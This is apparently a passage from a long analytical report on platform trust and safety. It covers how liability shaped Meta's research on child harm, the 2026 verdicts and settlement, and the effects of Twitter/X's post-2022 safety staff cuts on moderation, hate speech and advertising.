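The threat of fines gives Meta some reason to spend more on safety, but liability can also reduce a safety team's access to data. Measuring a harm creates documents that a jury may later read, so a company that fears liability may limit what its researchers study. In 2025 six current and former Meta researchers told Congress that the company's lawyers had limited research on children in this way, much of it in virtual reality (VR). Meta denies this. In 2026 two juries found Meta liable for harm to young users, and the company agreed to pay most American states a combined total of at least $12 billion.

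### Why a company might prefer not to know

The argument for not looking has four premises:

1. If researchers write down a finding of harm, a court may get to see it.
2. A company that knew about a harm pays more than one that didn't.
3. A company that doesn't look avoids the extra payment.
4. The saving is worth more to the company than what it would have learned.

Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a feature harms teenagers, and removing it would cost the company $300 million in lost advertising revenue. If the company keeps the feature and it is harmful, there is a 20% chance that a court orders the company to pay damages. The damages would be $500 million if nobody had written the harm down and $2 billion if somebody had.

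A company that never researches whether a feature is harmful expects to pay 50% × 20% × $500 million, or $50 million. If it does the research and finds harm, ignoring the finding would cost an expected $400 million, so it removes the feature for $300 million instead. It finds harm half the time, so doing the research costs $150 million on average. Skipping the research therefore saves the company $100 million on average, even though the research would lead it to remove a harmful feature.

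Internal research findings reach American courts through discovery, the pre-trial stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant documents, including emails and chat messages. Attorney-client privilege protects an email in which a researcher asks a lawyer for legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so the other side can still ask the researcher under oath how many users reported harassment. Copying a lawyer on a survey report doesn't make the report privileged either.

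Knowing about a danger also often increases the amount a company has to pay. Juries award punitive damages mainly when a company knew of a danger and did not act on it, and it is easier to prove that a company misled the public if its own files contradict its statements. The clearest case is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the American law on collecting data from children under 13. A service for the general public has duties under COPPA only if it actually knows that a user is under 13, which gives it a direct reason to avoid finding out whether its users are that young.

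But in many other cases ignorance is a poor defence. Courts usually hold a manufacturer responsible for dangers it should have known about, and they can treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as having known it. If a company destroys evidence to keep it out of a lawsuit, the judge may tell the jury to assume the evidence was damaging. Outsiders can also do their own research, as New Mexico's investigators did when they posed as children on Meta's apps before the state sued.

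The value of what a company would learn is the hardest part to judge. In the experiments that Motyl and Ellingson describe, the users Meta protected best became more engaged. Research on harm can therefore be worth money to the company, but its lawyers are responsible for lawsuits rather than for keeping users.

### The leak that changed the rules

Facebook's civic integrity team worked on election interference, misinformation and incitement to violence. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, the company broke up the team and spread its members across other departments. Facebook said it was merging the work into a larger integrity organisation so that more of the company would benefit. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, later said this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest enough to keep Facebook from being dangerous.

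Haugen left in 2021 with tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, many of which ordinary employees could read on Facebook's workplace network. She gave them to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them that September. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such issues. In a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company also said the claim that it ignored inconvenient findings was "just plain false".

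Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, then tightened its rules on research. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, Savage, a former Meta researcher, quotes an internal document's explanation that the company now had to balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of studying and sharing sensitive topics. Meta says the changes were meant to make research accurate and useful to product teams. Savage says a lawyer told her the aim was to "mitigate risk" to Meta.

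Both reasons could be real. A company that has just lost thousands of documents would tighten access to them even if it had nothing to hide. But the whistleblowers accuse Meta of also limiting what researchers may find, which is different from limiting who can read the findings.

### Lawyers in the research process

Jason Sattizahn, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024. He led research on user safety for Facebook Marketplace and then for the company's VR headsets. Cayce Savage was the lead and only researcher on young people in VR. Both testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025.

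In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn says that Meta researchers studying sensitive subjects had to get a lawyer's approval at every stage. He says the lawyers restricted topics, questions and methods, stopped studies under way, and softened or removed findings in finished reports. He also alleges that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

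Sattizahn's own surveys show why a lawyer might worry. In one, 0.16% of Marketplace users reported physical threats or assault in the past month. He multiplies this by about a billion users to get 1.6 million people a month. A jury might remember that figure, even though 0.16% of a 5,000-person survey would be eight respondents, and a few careless answers could change the estimate by hundreds of thousands.

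In VR, 44% of the users Jason Sattizahn surveyed reported some harm in the previous three weeks; 39% reported rudeness and 14% reported physical sexual advances. Among those harmed, 47% of women and 23% of men said it caused them anxiety or stress. Sattizahn says Meta then told him to remove questions about emotional harm from future surveys. When he objected, he says in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, a company lawyer replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

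If this account is right, the lawyers were not fixing a weak method. Deleting a question means the company can't tell whether a later safety feature reduced the distress, something a product team would badly want to know.

Savage wanted to find out how many young children used the headsets and what happened to them when they did. Meta was planning to lower the minimum age from 13 to 10, so she needed to talk to children aged 10 to 12. She says her assigned lawyer took several months just to identify a way to do this, and that the legal department never gave permission. She read about children's experiences in public app reviews instead.

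Months of legal review can keep a finding from influencing a decision. Savage says staff brought a six-month development cycle from Instagram. If a lawyer takes four months to approve a study and the study takes three, the product team will have finished before the results arrive, even though nobody has forbidden the research. The delay is also worse for a one-person team, because there is no colleague to deal with the lawyers while the researcher works on another study.

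The most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany in which a mother and her elder son talked to researchers about a younger boy's use of VR. Sattizahn says the research found that adults or other users had demanded sex acts and nude photos from children, and that Meta ordered him to erase the evidence. Meta neither confirmed nor disputed the events, but said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with privacy law, which requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

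Sattizahn and Savage reply that the mother consented, and that the law did not apply because nobody had interviewed the boy or recorded details that identified him. Their summary of European law is a little too narrow, because the law also protects information that other people supply about an identifiable child. If Meta had the mother's name on file, it might have been able to identify her son. Still, privacy law would explain destroying a recording much better than removing the result from a report, because Meta could have deleted the names and kept the finding.

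### Meta's denial and the 180 studies

Meta said that its lawyers advise researchers but don't approve or reject studies, that research leaders make those decisions, and that lawyers never edit results. It also said there was nothing controversial about advising researchers on attorney-client privilege. Savage replied that this would be uncontroversial if the lawyers only gave advice.

The two accounts of who approves studies may differ less than they seem to. Savage says that research managers repeatedly told staff to defer to the legal department. Sattizahn says that lawyers warned researchers they could avoid "negative outcomes" only by following legal advice. If managers always defer, the lawyers can veto studies in practice, even though someone else formally holds that power.

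Sattizahn's claim about editing is harder to reconcile. He says that, with rare exceptions, lawyers edited the results in every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. Saved drafts would show who changed which sentence. The whistleblowers gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents, so their account is stronger than a complaint from memory. But they are six people from a very large research staff, and they chose documents to support a case against the company.

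Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone also said that the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022, or about one a week. This is good evidence that Meta didn't stop studying these issues altogether. Sattizahn agrees that the research happened and says that he and the other whistleblowers did much of it, but he argues that the number means little if lawyers steered the studies away from actual harm. Savage adds that an approved study may never be done. Meta approved her project on checking users' ages but never carried it out. The company said it was already developing other tools, but she says the parental tools had come out before it approved her project.

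A company that wanted credit for research without the legal risk would probably approve many studies but avoid a few questions. It would have been more useful for Meta to report how many proposed studies of children it approved, compared with studies of adults, and how many changed after a lawyer read them.

### A halted study and 45 new jobs

Lawsuits have revealed an older example. In a study Meta designed, people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness. Meta halted the work and didn't publish the results, according to *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a summary of unsealed court filings by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project. One employee asked whether keeping bad results secret would make Meta look like tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful.

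The campaign group says Meta stopped the study because of harmful media coverage. That could mean executives feared bad headlines, or that headlines had already influenced the participants. People who have read that Instagram makes users unhappy may expect to feel better without it, and so report feeling better. Meta has said publicly that the method was flawed, which fits the second interpretation.

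The objection is scientifically reasonable, since people in such a study know whether they have quit, but it is a reason to improve the study. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they expected and checked whether the effect was just as large among people who expected nothing. The employee's message also shows how stopping research can create more damaging evidence than the research itself, because a jury can argue about what a week without Facebook proves but will easily understand a comparison with tobacco.

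In August 2021 Nick Clegg, then Meta's vice president of global affairs, asked Mark Zuckerberg for 45 more employees to work on bullying, harassment, self-harm and other threats to children's safety and well-being. Zuckerberg rejected the request, according to emails released by Congress and cited in Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff* (2024). The product chief, Chris Cox, and the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, had supported it.

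In November, Clegg asked for fewer than the 45 in his first proposal, which he acknowledged "was not funded", according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the blog Awesome Capital (2024). He reduced his request even though the Haugen stories had come out between the two emails.

Meta could easily have afforded the 45 people. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, they would have cost $22.5 million, less than half of 1% of the $5 billion Meta said it would spend on safety and security that year. In the lines that have become public, Clegg argued for the money mainly by appealing to the fear of regulation, rather than to children's welfare. He called the work "increasingly urgent" from "a policy perspective" and pointed to politicians in America, Britain, Europe and Australia. It didn't work. Congress released no replies from Zuckerberg, so it isn't clear whether he thought the work unimportant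 or wanted the existing staff to do it.

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook employee who had returned to advise Instagram's well-being team, also got no answer from Zuckerberg, according to his court testimony in August 2026 (MLex, 2026). He said he had emailed a warning that mentioned his own daughter's experiences on Instagram, and that he and Zuckerberg had once worked closely together. The lack of a reply doesn't prove that Zuckerberg was indifferent, since a written answer could also have become evidence in court.

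### Two verdicts and a settlement

Both juries decided against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and the state won $375 million in civil fines. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), a judge later likened Meta to a polluting factory and ordered it to change its apps and pay another $567 million to reduce the harm. The total came to about $942 million.

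In Los Angeles, a jury awarded about $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said that Instagram and YouTube had caused her anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body. It found both Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive features, as Fortune reported. The sum is tiny for either company, but many other people and about 1,200 school districts are also suing.

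The states' federal case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Meta settled in the second week, and the judge signed the agreement on 26 August. Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability.

Reports of the amount range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. The court papers, which PPC Land goes through line by line, explain most of the difference:

| Payment | Guaranteed | Only if rivals join | Maximum |
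|---|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to the states and territories | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion | $16.68 billion |
| Earlier complaints about sharing users' data | $0.46 billion | none | $0.46 billion |
| Subtotal | $12.12 billion | $5.02 billion | $17.14 billion |
| The states' legal costs | $0.08 billion | none | $0.08 billion |
| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion | $17.21 billion |

The states announced a maximum of $17.1 billion and a minimum of $12.1 billion, which match the subtotal. They seem to have left out the money for their own legal costs. Meta's figure of about $18 billion is roughly $800 million more than the papers support, and the company didn't explain the gap in its announcement. Of the total, $459 million settles privacy complaints unrelated to teenagers' mental health.

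The number of states depends on which stage of the case a report describes. According to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026), four states took part in the August trial: California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. The federal lawsuit had 29 states, the number Fortune gives alongside the $17.1 billion. The settlement also covers states outside that lawsuit. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) gives a total of 51, made up of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The only states missing from the list in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) are Florida, New Mexico and Texas.

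Meta will pay the extra $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits on teenagers' use and the richest of them also owe the states money. Meta has publicly urged its rivals to join, and says it would rather pay more than be the only company that locks teenagers out.

The guaranteed payments come to about $1.2 billion a year, less than two days of Meta's current advertising revenue. The states will label at least half the money as restitution, which companies can generally deduct from their taxable income. If Meta deducts half the guaranteed sum, it will save about $1.3 billion in tax at the 21% federal rate.

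The changes to the apps may therefore cost Meta more than the payments. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and Meta must block them from midnight to 6 a.m. They can't lift either restriction without a parent. Messaging and watching videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, so the effect on advertising is hard to predict.

### What the auditor can see

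An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies with the settlement. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor can see relevant company data, systems and records and talk to staff, as long as the material isn't privileged. The auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general from both parties and publishes summaries. The courts can enforce the settlement, and most of its duties last ten years.

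This is much better access than any outsider had before, but it excludes privileged material, so the auditor will see less if Meta labels more of its research as legal advice. Courts can reject an excessive claim of privilege, but only if somebody knows that the document exists. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from its published assessment. A similar rule for Meta's auditor would at least show how often Meta relied on privilege.

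Under the settlement, Meta must also estimate the ages of teenagers and adults on its apps within a year, and accredited outsiders must test its methods. If it uses a commercial method, it can mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17 for adults. Within two years, it must run a model on every account to detect children under 13. Sattizahn had told senators that Meta avoided collecting better data on age because it would have had to remove many accounts.

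The auditor checks whether Meta complies with these duties, which is a narrower job than asking what the company has chosen not to study. The app changes apply to Facebook and Instagram, whereas much of the testimony was about VR. Lawsuits by private plaintiffs and school districts also continue. Their lawyers will read the auditor's public summaries, so Meta still has a reason to dispute any unfavourable wording.

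### Two more researchers lose their jobs

Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, two of the six who went to Congress in May 2025, did so anonymously while still working at Meta. They now allege that Meta dismissed them for it. Grassley (2026), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee to Zuckerberg and other executives, includes their lawyers' account. Meta told DeFriez in January 2026 that it was eliminating his job, and it dismissed Sevedge in May. The lawyers say that both men had excellent performance reviews and that each was the only person on his team to lose his job.

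Meta's only answer in the lawyers' account is that the dismissals were part of a reorganisation. Grassley asked the company to respond by 5 August.

The timing and an earlier incident give the allegation some support. When the Washington Post reported on the disclosures in September 2025, DeFriez shared the article on Meta's internal network, and the human resources department quickly deleted his post. His manager then told him that the department had been monitoring him for seven months. The monitoring would have begun around February 2025, before he went to Congress, so it can't have been a response to that disclosure, but the manager linked it to DeFriez's earlier complaints about internal censorship.

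The dispute depends largely on whether Meta knew who the anonymous researchers were. The researchers' lawyers say Meta could have identified them from their job descriptions, quoted messages and records of who had opened which files. They also say Meta asked Sattizahn for the two names in November 2025 and again when he testified in New Mexico in February 2026. If Meta was still unsure in February, it's harder to argue that it dismissed DeFriez in January for being one of them. But Meta may have already known and wanted confirmation under oath. Records showing when Meta drew up its list of jobs to cut, and who drew it up, would be better evidence than either side's description of Meta's motives.

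### Whether the lawsuits helped

The lawsuits did a lot for Meta's young users. They revealed a study that the company had stopped, and they forced changes that executives had not made voluntarily. Clegg warned about regulators when he asked for 45 people, and he didn't get them. Five years later, the states won time limits, age checks and an auditor. The lawsuits also punished concealment, and a company that paid more because it hid a finding has learned something useful about the third premise.

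Other companies may draw a different lesson, however. Meta employed researchers who asked difficult questions, and those researchers' surveys, messages and testimony helped its opponents. An executive at a smaller firm could conclude that Meta should have hidden the research more carefully, or that it should never have hired the researchers, because research that was never done cannot be used against a company.

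The evidence doesn't show which of these effects is larger. YouTube lost in Los Angeles alongside Meta, so a company can lose a case without a whistleblower like Frances Haugen. It would help to compare firms' spending on research into harm before and after the 2026 verdicts, but companies rarely publish those figures. Sattizahn and Savage's account suggests that Meta's controls were partly self-defeating. Researchers could still remember recordings that had been deleted, and Meta's lawyers ended up cross-examining Sattizahn in front of a jury.

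### Rewarding companies for looking

One remedy is to stop plaintiffs from using a company's good-faith research in court. American law already has a few protections of this kind. If a shop repairs a broken step after somebody falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. A 2005 law keeps hospitals' reports to specialised safety organisations out of most malpractice cases, though patients can still get their medical records.

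Another remedy is a duty to investigate, under which a court would treat a company that failed to look as if it had known. The invented company from earlier, with its $300 million feature, would respond very differently to the two:

| Rule | Expected cost of never looking | Expected cost of looking | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written findings count against the company | $50 million | $150 million | Doesn't look |
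| Courts can't see the research | $50 million | $50 million | May look, but keeps the feature |
| Not looking counts as knowing | $200 million | $150 million | Looks and removes the feature |
| The last two rules together | $200 million | $50 million | Looks, but keeps the feature |

On its own, protecting research findings from disclosure in court removes the company's reason to avoid doing the research, but it also removes the pressure to act on the results. If no court can see the finding, keeping the harmful feature costs an expected $100 million and removing it costs $300 million, so the company has a financial reason to keep it. Combining the protection with a duty to investigate undermines the duty, because the company can do the research and then safely ignore it.

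Protecting the research works better when the company doesn't know in advance how expensive a problem will be to fix. Suppose the fix is equally likely to cost $20 million or $600 million, and only research can show which. Under the first rule, doing the research costs an expected $105 million, so the company doesn't do it. If the research is protected, doing it costs $30 million, so the company does it and makes the fix if it turns out to be cheap. Many real problems probably have cheap fixes that nobody has looked for. Sattizahn says Marketplace refused even to end one-click messaging between strangers.

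Under this protection, plaintiffs like KGM would lose some of their best evidence. A judge would also have to decide which research was done in good faith. If the whistleblowers are right that Meta's lawyers removed questions about distress from its surveys, those surveys would be unlikely to qualify.

A duty to investigate has the opposite weakness, because a company can satisfy it with many harmless studies. This is roughly what Sattizahn says about the 180 studies, so someone outside the company has to choose at least some of the research questions. Sattizahn proposes outside audits, a public library of internal research with private details removed, and better access for independent researchers. He doubts that Meta would agree to these unless the government required it. He says that in an earlier programme for academics studying Instagram and well-being, Meta kept control over data requests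 and withheld the posts that people had seen.

Meta would object that sharing posts endangers users' privacy, and the objection is fair, though it also suits the company. Meta could reduce the risk by having vetted researchers work with the data in secure rooms and not letting them take it away, but it would have to pay for the rooms out of the same safety budget.

The August settlement takes a more practical approach by putting Meta at a disadvantage if it fails to investigate particular questions. If a new user claims to be an adult and Meta hasn't checked their age within 14 days, it must class them as a teenager. However, according to PPC Land, only two protections then apply: limits on contact from suspicious adults and more age-appropriate recommendations. Meta must also interrupt teenagers with reminders after long sessions. It gets the benefit of the doubt about whether it has complied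 only if it has studied how well the reminders work and recorded either what it changed or why it changed nothing.

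## Twitter and X after the 2022 staff cuts

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in late October 2022, fired many of its top executives and cut its workforce by around 80%, including some of the trust and safety staff. Most posts on the platform are public, and regulators in Australia and the European Union later made the company disclose its staffing, so outsiders can compare the platform before and after the cuts. This is the closest thing the industry has to an experiment on the effect of safety staff. However, Musk also changed the rules, let banned users return and made data harder for outsiders to get, so the effect of the staff cuts is hard to isolate. The company clearly answered complaints more slowly afterwards, and having fewer staff probably explains part of the delay. There is much weaker evidence that the staff cuts caused the rise in hate speech or drove away advertisers.

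### Which jobs went

In June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to question the company about hate speech. eSafety's *Summary of response to non-periodic notice issued to X Corp. (Twitter)* (2024) gives the staff numbers for the day before the purchase and for seven months later:

| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
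| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators on the company's payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators working for contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Moderators of both kinds, taken together, lost the smallest share of their jobs. Their number fell 13%, from 2,720 to 2,356. If the first row includes them, as seems likely, the rest of the safety staff fell 63%, from 1,342 to 493. That group would include the engineers who build detection software. X supplied these figures. eSafety found that X had not complied with the notice, though X provided some of the missing information after the deadline.

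X has since published moderator counts in its transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. It had 2,294 moderators in November 2023, close to the last Australian figure. These moderators handle reports from all over the world, so both figures seem to cover the same workforce. The count fell to 1,849 in the next transparency report and to 1,275 in the autumn of 2024. Social Media Today noted in April 2025 that X had then added 211 people, but by that October the count was down to 1,352. According to Social Media Today, the report for the second half of 2025 gives 1,059.

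X made most of its cuts to moderators well after the takeover. It lost 13% of them in Musk's first seven months and another 54% between November 2023 and the latest report. The best-known studies of hate speech on the platform stop in the middle of 2023, after X had lost most of its safety engineers but before it lost most of its moderators.

Moderation was reduced more in some languages than in others. The European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024) says that moderation coverage fell from 11 EU languages to 7 within a few months. In X's *DSA Transparency Report* for April to September 2024, 1,117 of the 1,275 moderators have English as their main working language. The report lists one Polish speaker for Poland's 9.1 million monthly visitors and nobody fluent in Dutch for the 8.4 million in the Netherlands. Its breakdown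 of moderators by experience adds up to 1,329 people instead of 1,275, so small differences between reports may not mean much.

### Slower answers to complaints

The median time to respond to a report of a hateful tweet rose from 10 hours before the purchase to 12 hours afterwards. For hateful direct messages, it rose from 16 hours to 28. X had software to look for hateful tweets but not hateful direct messages, so it relied entirely on users to report those.

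Having fewer moderators would probably cause delays, and in a busy team even a small cut can cause a long delay. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time to deal with a report, in hours, is 1/(*c* − *r*), where *c* is the number of reports the team can handle in an hour and *r* is the number that arrive. A team that can handle 100 an hour and receives 80 takes an average of 1/20 of an hour, or three minutes. If the team loses a tenth of its capacity, the average doubles to six minutes.

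But the number of reports was also growing. Australian users reported hateful conduct about 865,000 times in the nine months before the purchase and about 830,000 times in the seven months after it, an increase of 23%, from roughly 3,100 reports a day to 3,800. If the rest of the world followed the same pattern, each moderator had about 42% more reports to handle, due more to the extra reports than to the loss of moderators. Musk's other changes may have caused some of the extra reports.

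eSafety found no significant difference in how X judged the reports. It upheld 0.86% of them before the purchase and 0.75% afterwards. Because more reports were arriving, this works out at about 27 confirmed violations a day in Australia before and 29 after. X was therefore still enforcing its policy on reported posts at about the old rate, only later. The figures leave out hateful posts that nobody reported, which are the ones that the engineers' software was supposed to find.

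### Hate speech and fake accounts

The first academic study, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), sampled users who had posted hateful tweets and compared how often they did so in the month before the purchase and the month after. Their average daily number of hateful tweets nearly doubled. This is weak evidence of a lasting change, because a month is short and the sample included only people already known to post hate. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks extremism, counted antisemitic tweets in English over nine months and found that the weekly average rose from 6,204 to 12,762.

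*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) covers January 2022 to June 2023, including all of Musk's time as chief executive. The researchers found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than in the months before he bought the company, and that it stayed high until at least May 2023. Musk had also promised to "defeat the spam bots", but they found that inauthentic accounts, which people often use for spam and propaganda, were no less active and possibly more active.

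An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considered the newer study more robust because it covers a longer period. The expert also described a dispute over the earlier work, which counted posts containing words from a list. Other researchers objected that the list included "retarded", which they regard as a general insult rather than an attack on a minority. If one word becomes a popular insult, the count can rise a lot without a matching rise in hatred of any group.

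The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that the staff cuts caused the increase. Hickey and colleagues date its start to just before Musk bought the company, when the old safety staff were still at work. Some users may have been expecting looser rules, or the cause may have been unrelated. The cuts could still have helped keep the rate high through the following spring.

Musk said in November 2022 that views of hate speech had fallen below their level before he bought Twitter. Views could fall even if the number of hateful posts rose, because X shows some posts to fewer people instead of deleting them, a policy it calls "Freedom of Speech, not Reach". By July 2023 it had put labels on more than 700,000 posts that broke its hateful conduct rules, and it said that a labelled post got 81% fewer views than an ordinary one.

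If the number of hateful posts rose by 50%, X would have to find and label about 41% of them to keep their total views at the old level. This assumes that each post would normally get the same number of views, that a label cuts those views by 81%, and that X labelled none of these posts before. If X now labels a share *s* of them, total views are 1.5 × (1 − 0.81*s*) times the old level. Nobody outside the company knows what share it did label, but losing 80% of its safety engineers presumably made such labelling harder.

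### Separating the staff from everything else

In November 2022 Musk announced a general amnesty for banned accounts. X reinstated 6,103 accounts that eSafety understands to be Australian, including 194 it had suspended for hateful conduct. It gave the reinstated accounts no extra scrutiny. Musk had said a new council with diverse views would meet before any major reinstatement. Instead, the company disbanded its existing council of outside safety advisers that December and didn't replace it.

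According to Women's Agenda's *A perfect storm*, Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, called the combination of returning offenders and fewer staff "a perfect storm". If she is right, nobody can divide the blame neatly between the two, because banned users who return do more damage when fewer people are watching them.

Staffing is most directly connected with the slower answers, the loss of language coverage and the loss of people able to build new tools. The change in hate speech is much harder to attribute to staffing, because a full safety team would also have left up any post that the new rules allowed and restored any account that the company's owner wanted back. Meta's anti-scam team in China, which had one narrow job, gives a clearer before-and-after comparison.

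In 2025, X stopped using an outside company that helped it detect child sexual abuse material, and said it was using its own technology instead. NBC then found hundreds of posts an hour advertising such material for sale, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* X still banned the material, so a change of policy can't explain the posts. The loss of the outside tool could explain them, but criminals may have changed their methods at the same time, and there is no comparable count from before the switch.

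The languages that X dropped in early 2024 could provide a better test. The owner, the rules and the returning users affected every language, but only some languages lost reviewers. Researchers could compare changes in response times and the number of hateful posts between the four dropped languages and the seven that X kept. The two groups wouldn't match perfectly, because X probably dropped languages with few reports, but the comparison would rule out most of the other explanations.

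### The advertisers who left

Twitter earned about $2.2 billion from advertising in the first half of 2022. X earned $710 million in the first half of 2026, according to figures from its current owner, SpaceX, reported by Social Media Today. That is a fall of about two-thirds.

X had 1,213 fewer safety staff after seven months. If each cost $100,000 a year, an assumed figure for a mixture of engineers and contractors, X saved about $121 million a year. Its annual advertising revenue has fallen by about $3 billion. If the safety cuts caused more than about 4% of that fall, they cost X more than they saved.

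The staff cuts may well have caused only part of X's loss of advertisers. Motyl and Ellingson point out that many of the largest advertisers left after Musk himself spread conspiracy theories and seemed to endorse antisemitic ones. Meta also laid off safety staff and later loosened its rules, but it didn't lose advertisers on this scale. Advertisers depend on Meta more than on X, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a smaller safety team doesn't drive most advertisers away by itself.

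### The case for a smaller team

X says it wants to reduce risks "without unnecessarily restricting" its users, especially their freedom of expression. Musk had promised a platform for free speech, and many American conservatives had accused the old Twitter and its rivals of censoring them. In *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, Jackson (2025) replies that there was little evidence of political bias. Jackson helped investigate social media's role for the congressional committee on the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and is a firm critic of the companies.

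The Australian figures are the best evidence that the old team was too large. X confirmed about as many violations a day with 30% fewer safety staff, and the typical response to a report about a tweet took only two hours longer. An owner could reasonably decide that saving more than a thousand salaries was worth a two-hour delay. The 12-hour delay for direct messages is harder to defend on those grounds, since the person reporting one may be facing threats or harassment.

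Whether the old team removed too much is mainly a question about the rules. A company that decides to delete fewer posts may still need plenty of staff to apply that decision consistently and hear appeals.

X relies on two partial substitutes for staff. One is Community Notes, which lets volunteers add context to misleading posts and shows a note when people who usually disagree find it helpful. The system costs little and can correct a false claim without deleting the post. It doesn't help someone receiving abuse in private messages, and it wasn't designed to catch fraudsters or networks of fake accounts.

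The other is automation. X says it checks new detection software against human decisions before using it, and lets the software act alone only where its record is accurate enough. Appeals give some idea of how well this works. X reports that in the six months to September 2024, people appealed against 3.1% of the automated decisions to limit the reach of English posts for hateful conduct, and won 57% of those appeals. For decisions made by moderators, the figures were 1.9% and 45%. X therefore reversed about 18 of every 1,000 automated decisions on appeal, and 9 of every 1,000 human ones.

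Software and moderators may get different kinds of posts, so this doesn't prove that the software is less accurate. But it gives a company that worries about silencing people a reason to keep human reviewers. X also trains its abuse detector on past violations and on some cases that moderators have reviewed. With fewer moderators, it has fewer new examples, so the detector may slowly become outdated.

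### The retreat at other companies

Musk's cuts went furthest, but Meta, Google and Microsoft also laid off safety staff from 2022. Technology shares had fallen after the pandemic boom, and companies were cutting jobs of every kind. In March 2023 the law professor Kate Klonick declared "the end of the golden age of tech accountability", as executives began to treat safety teams as cost centres.

Companies then had a political reason to change their rules as well. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Meta dropped its commitments to fact-checking, adopted user-written notes like X's, and created exceptions that allowed some attacks on women, immigrants and transgender people. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, thinks Meta did this to win Trump's favour. Meta also began using AI instead of people to assess the risks of new products. Google retreated from fact-checking more quietly.

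These decisions limit what a bigger budget could achieve. A company with excellent software for finding hate speech still won't remove a post that its policy now permits. Counting safety jobs would not reveal such a policy change.

Safety leaders said almost nothing about this in public. Newton spent months waiting for one to resign in protest or defend the work on the record. At the industry's annual conference in July 2025, staff told him they feared for their jobs and, because of threats from the public, for their safety. Several also said their daily work had hardly changed. New child safety laws meant they had to introduce age checks and build systems to detect grooming, so some legally required work grew while other work shrank.

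### Can companies be persuaded?

People in the field disagree about what to do next. In January 2024, Motyl and Ellingson tried to persuade companies that cutting safety staff is a false economy, arguing that the savings are small compared with regulators' fines, lost advertising and users driven away by bad experiences. Some safety staff make the same case. University of Washington researchers interviewed 20 people in the field for a 2025 study, *The End of Trust and Safety?* One interviewee called the work "a profit enabler" rather than a cost centre, and another said that Coca-Cola would not advertise next to a white supremacist post.

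Jackson thinks this overestimates their influence. He argues that executives have seen rivals cut safety work and survive, and that only state power or a mass consumer movement may be able to change their minds. His example is Brazil, where the Supreme Court threatened to ban X and the company obeyed its orders. He also points out that Meta's shares reached a record high after it loosened its hate speech rules. That is weak evidence that the change helped the company, because investors were excited about AI at the time.

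Jackson also wrote in July 2025 that X seemed to have recovered, with some evidence that advertisers were returning. But X's advertising revenue was 18% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The persuaders were therefore right that X would keep losing money, even if the safety cuts caused only part of the loss.

Yet their remedy failed at X. Musk could see advertising revenue falling, but the company still cut more than half of its remaining moderators. X now belongs to SpaceX and supplies posts that help train the models of xAI, Musk's AI company, so it may be able to keep going with a weak advertising business. An owner with other reasons to run a platform, or other money to fund it, can ignore the commercial case for safety even when that case is correct.

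Persuasion is more likely to work when customers can see the harm and the company needs to keep them. Governments can compel companies in the remaining cases, as Taiwan did when it threatened to fine Meta for each unverified ad. But Jackson concedes that authoritarian governments use the same powers to suppress critics. Newton sees clear benefits in EU law but partly blames it for the field's shift towards compliance paperwork.

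### Public posts and private conversations

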